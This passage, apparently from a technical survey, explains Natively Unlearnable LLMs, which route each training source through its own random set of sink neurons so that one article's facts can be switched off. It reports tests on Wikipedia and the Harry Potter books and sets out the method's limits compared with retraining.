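Reserving weights works for a few subjects, but a newspaper may later ask for any one of a million articles to be removed. Ghosal and colleagues designed Natively Unlearnable LLMs (NULLs) for this case. In each feedforward layer, some neurons form a backbone that is active for all text. The rest are "sink" neurons, and each source uses a small random subset of them.

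Their Wikipedia model treats each of about 6 million articles as a source. Every layer has 500 backbone neurons and 8,000 sinks, and each article uses 100 of the sinks. Training has four steps:

1. The article's title seeds a random number generator, which always picks the same 100 sinks for that title.
2. The model computes the layer's activations as usual and multiplies them by a mask, $m_s$, that is 1 for the backbone and the article's sinks and 0 for the other 7,900 neurons.
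3. The masked activations pass to the rest of the network, so 600 of the 8,500 neurons affect the prediction.
4. The gradients update the backbone and the active sinks. The other sinks receive no update, because they did not contribute to the output.

The mask adds one multiplication to each layer:

$$\text{output}=W_{\text{out}}\,(m_s\odot a(x))$$

where $a(x)$ is the layer's activations, $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry, and $W_{\text{out}}$ is the layer's final weight matrix.

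Different articles can share sinks. Each of an article's 100 sinks has a 100 in 8,000 chance, or 1.25%, of also being assigned to another given article, so two articles share $100\times 0.0125=1.25$ sinks per layer on average, and about 28% of pairs share none. Giving every article 100 neurons of its own would require 600 million neurons per layer. Sharing reduces this to 8,000, but each sink is then shared by about 75,000 articles.

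Because the masks are chosen at random, even articles about similar subjects get unrelated masks. Two accounts of the same earthquake share no more sinks on average than either shares with a recipe.

### Why unique facts settle in the sinks

The separation comes from how much interference each kind of neuron receives, not from labels marking which facts are unique to an article. Suppose only one article names a particular station manager. During each pass through Wikipedia, training on that article updates both the backbone and the article's own sinks toward the name. Before the next pass, the backbone receives updates from 6 million other articles, while each of the article's sinks receives updates from only about 75,000.

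An invented rate of forgetting illustrates this difference. If each update from another article erased one millionth of what a neuron had stored about the name, a backbone neuron would still have about 0.25% of it by the next pass, and a sink would have about 93%.

The sinks therefore learn the name before the backbone does. Once the model predicts the name correctly, the loss and gradient on that text are small. The backbone then has little pressure to learn the name, and other updates gradually erase any trace it stored. By contrast, when thousands of articles repeat a fact, the backbone is repeatedly updated toward it, while each article's sinks would have to learn it separately.

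It is less clear where the model stores facts that appear in only two or three articles. The backbone trains on them hardly more often than on unique facts, so by the same reasoning they could be stored mostly in the sinks of those articles.

### Comparing NULLs with retraining

Ghosal and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter model for seven passes over Wikipedia. They tested it with fill-in-the-blank questions made from sentences in the articles, each with a correct answer and several plausible wrong ones. They scored the model by its truth ratio, which is the length-adjusted probability of the correct answer divided by the average for the wrong answers. They counted a fact as known if the ratio was above 1.

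To remove an article, they switched off its sinks and switched on those of the article most similar to it. They compared the result with a model retrained without the article:

| Kind of fact | Model retrained without the article | NULLs with the article's sinks off |
|---|---|---|
| Unique: only in the article, and not guessable from other text | Lost | Lost |
| Inferred: only in the article, but guessable from other text | Kept | Kept |
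| Shared: in several articles | Kept | Kept |

The average truth ratios matched retraining for all three kinds. The researchers also used gradient ascent and NPO to remove articles, running each method for up to five passes over the target article. Both lowered the truth ratio for shared facts about as fast as for facts found only in the target. The researchers describe no retain loss for either method, so these were weak versions. But in the DUSK experiments, models still lost shared facts when trained with retain losses.

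The design suggests that the shared facts survived in the backbone, but they may have come from the neighbouring article's sinks. Those sinks were on during the tests, and the article may well state the same facts, so we can't tell from the tests which explanation is right. This makes no difference when removing a single article, because the neighbouring article is still a legitimate source.

The second test used the seven Harry Potter books. The researchers sorted ordinary web text into 5,000 clusters by meaning, then mixed in the books as one more source. With the books' sinks off, the model matched one that had never trained on the books, both in its loss on their text and in its answers to 200 questions. Given the opening words of the first novel, it wrote about a city council meeting with the sinks off and mentioned Hogwarts and Dudley with them on.

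Automatically optimised prompts were also no better at extracting text from NULLs than from the retrained model, and fine-tuning on part of the books restored the rest at the same rate in both models. By contrast, fewer than ten steps of such fine-tuning reversed the effect of NPO on a standard model.

In a further experiment on a quarter of Wikipedia, the model learned fewer article-specific facts as articles shared more sinks. Slightly more of those facts also survived removal, which means that some had leaked into the backbone. When each article had more sinks and the proportion shared stayed constant, the model learned more and removal was no less reliable. The average truth ratio rose from about 1 with 50 sinks to about 5.8 with 250.

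The design seemed to do little harm to general ability. NULLs averaged 56.0% on four standard tests, and a standard model of the same size averaged 55.5%. These tests are weak evidence, because both models did poorly on some of them. On Winogrande, where guessing gives 50%, they scored 53% and 51%.

### What happens after many requests?

Switching off an article's mask leaves the weights of its sinks in the model, so someone with the model's weights and the article's title could switch the mask on again. Ghosal and colleagues mention a permanent alternative, setting the sinks' weights to zero, but they tested only the reversible method.

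Permanently deleting an article's sinks would damage other articles, because each sink serves about 75,000 articles. Each deletion removes, on average, 1.25% of every other article's sinks. After $k$ deletions, an article keeps a fraction $0.9875^k$ of its sinks, which is about half after 55 deletions, a number a newspaper archive could reach in a day. A larger pool would delay the problem but not remove it, so the design as tested suits a developer who keeps the weights private and controls which masks users can reach.

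The model also has to find the right sinks for each question, which it does by comparing the prompt with a stored embedding of each source and choosing the closest. In the tests with an article switched on, the researchers supplied the correct mask, so the results do not show how often this search would succeed. A question that draws on several articles would activate the sinks of only one, which Ghosal and colleagues leave to later work.

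### Choosing the sources before training

All these methods, except filtering the data and training again from scratch, can remove only what the developer separated in advance. If NULLs has one mask for each newspaper, it cannot remove a single article. If it has one mask for each article, it can remove a newspaper by switching off the masks for all its articles, but only if the developer recorded which articles belong to it. Neither division fits a request about one person whose details appear in parts of many articles. The researchers tested only requests that matched the sources they had defined.

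The methods also assume that the sources don't overlap, but in real text they often do. Lines from "Never Gonna Give You Up", for example, turned up in a Python file and a restaurant column. If a model had a separate module for lyrics websites, deleting it would leave the lines learned from those other documents. Shi and colleagues built their datasets to be disjoint, but a news article copied to a blog could have reached the public model, which stays in place after every deletion.

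Most of the evidence comes from small models. Selective gradient masking has been tested at up to 254 million parameters, NULLs at 1 billion and the modules of Roland and colleagues at 5 billion. FlexOlmo is larger, but it separates only eight datasets. It is also unclear whether the separation survives later training. Developers usually fine-tune a model to follow instructions before releasing it, and Ghosal and colleagues did not test whether sources could still be removed cleanly from a NULLs model afterwards.

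### Facts that survive the removal of any one source

In the earlier earthquake example, both the newspaper article A and the Wikipedia entry B give the magnitude. A model retrained without A would still learn the magnitude from B, so an edit that removes A as a source should leave it in place.

If the developer wants everything about the earthquake gone, they would have to remove A, B and every other source that gives its magnitude. Even then, the designs would not all give the same result. The table shows what each design would probably do, judging by how it works.

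| Design | After removing A | After removing A and B |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering and retraining | Magnitude stays | Magnitude is lost |
| Separate module for each source | Stays, in B's module | Lost, unless the public model also learned it |
| One set of reserved weights for all earthquake text | Cannot remove A alone | Lost, apart from leakage |
| NULLs | Stays | Lost if it was in the two articles' sinks, kept if it was in the backbone |

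The entry for NULLs shows a limit even on source removal. Suppose one publisher owns a thousand articles that all repeat a fact found nowhere else. The backbone will probably learn the fact because so many sources repeat it. The fact then stays even if the developer switches off all thousand articles, although a model retrained without them would not know it. Treating the publisher as a single source from the start would avoid this, since all its articles would share the same sinks. Ghosal and colleagues removed one source at a time, so their tests could not detect the problem.

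Removing a subject requires labels for it wherever it appears, which is closer to what gradient masking uses. The weights that gradient masking reserves can collect knowledge from many sources at once, and absorption can capture some of the unlabelled text. But subjects still share text, which makes them hard to isolate. In the Wikipedia experiment, removing biology this way also removed a large part of what the model had learned about medicine, chemistry and the environment.
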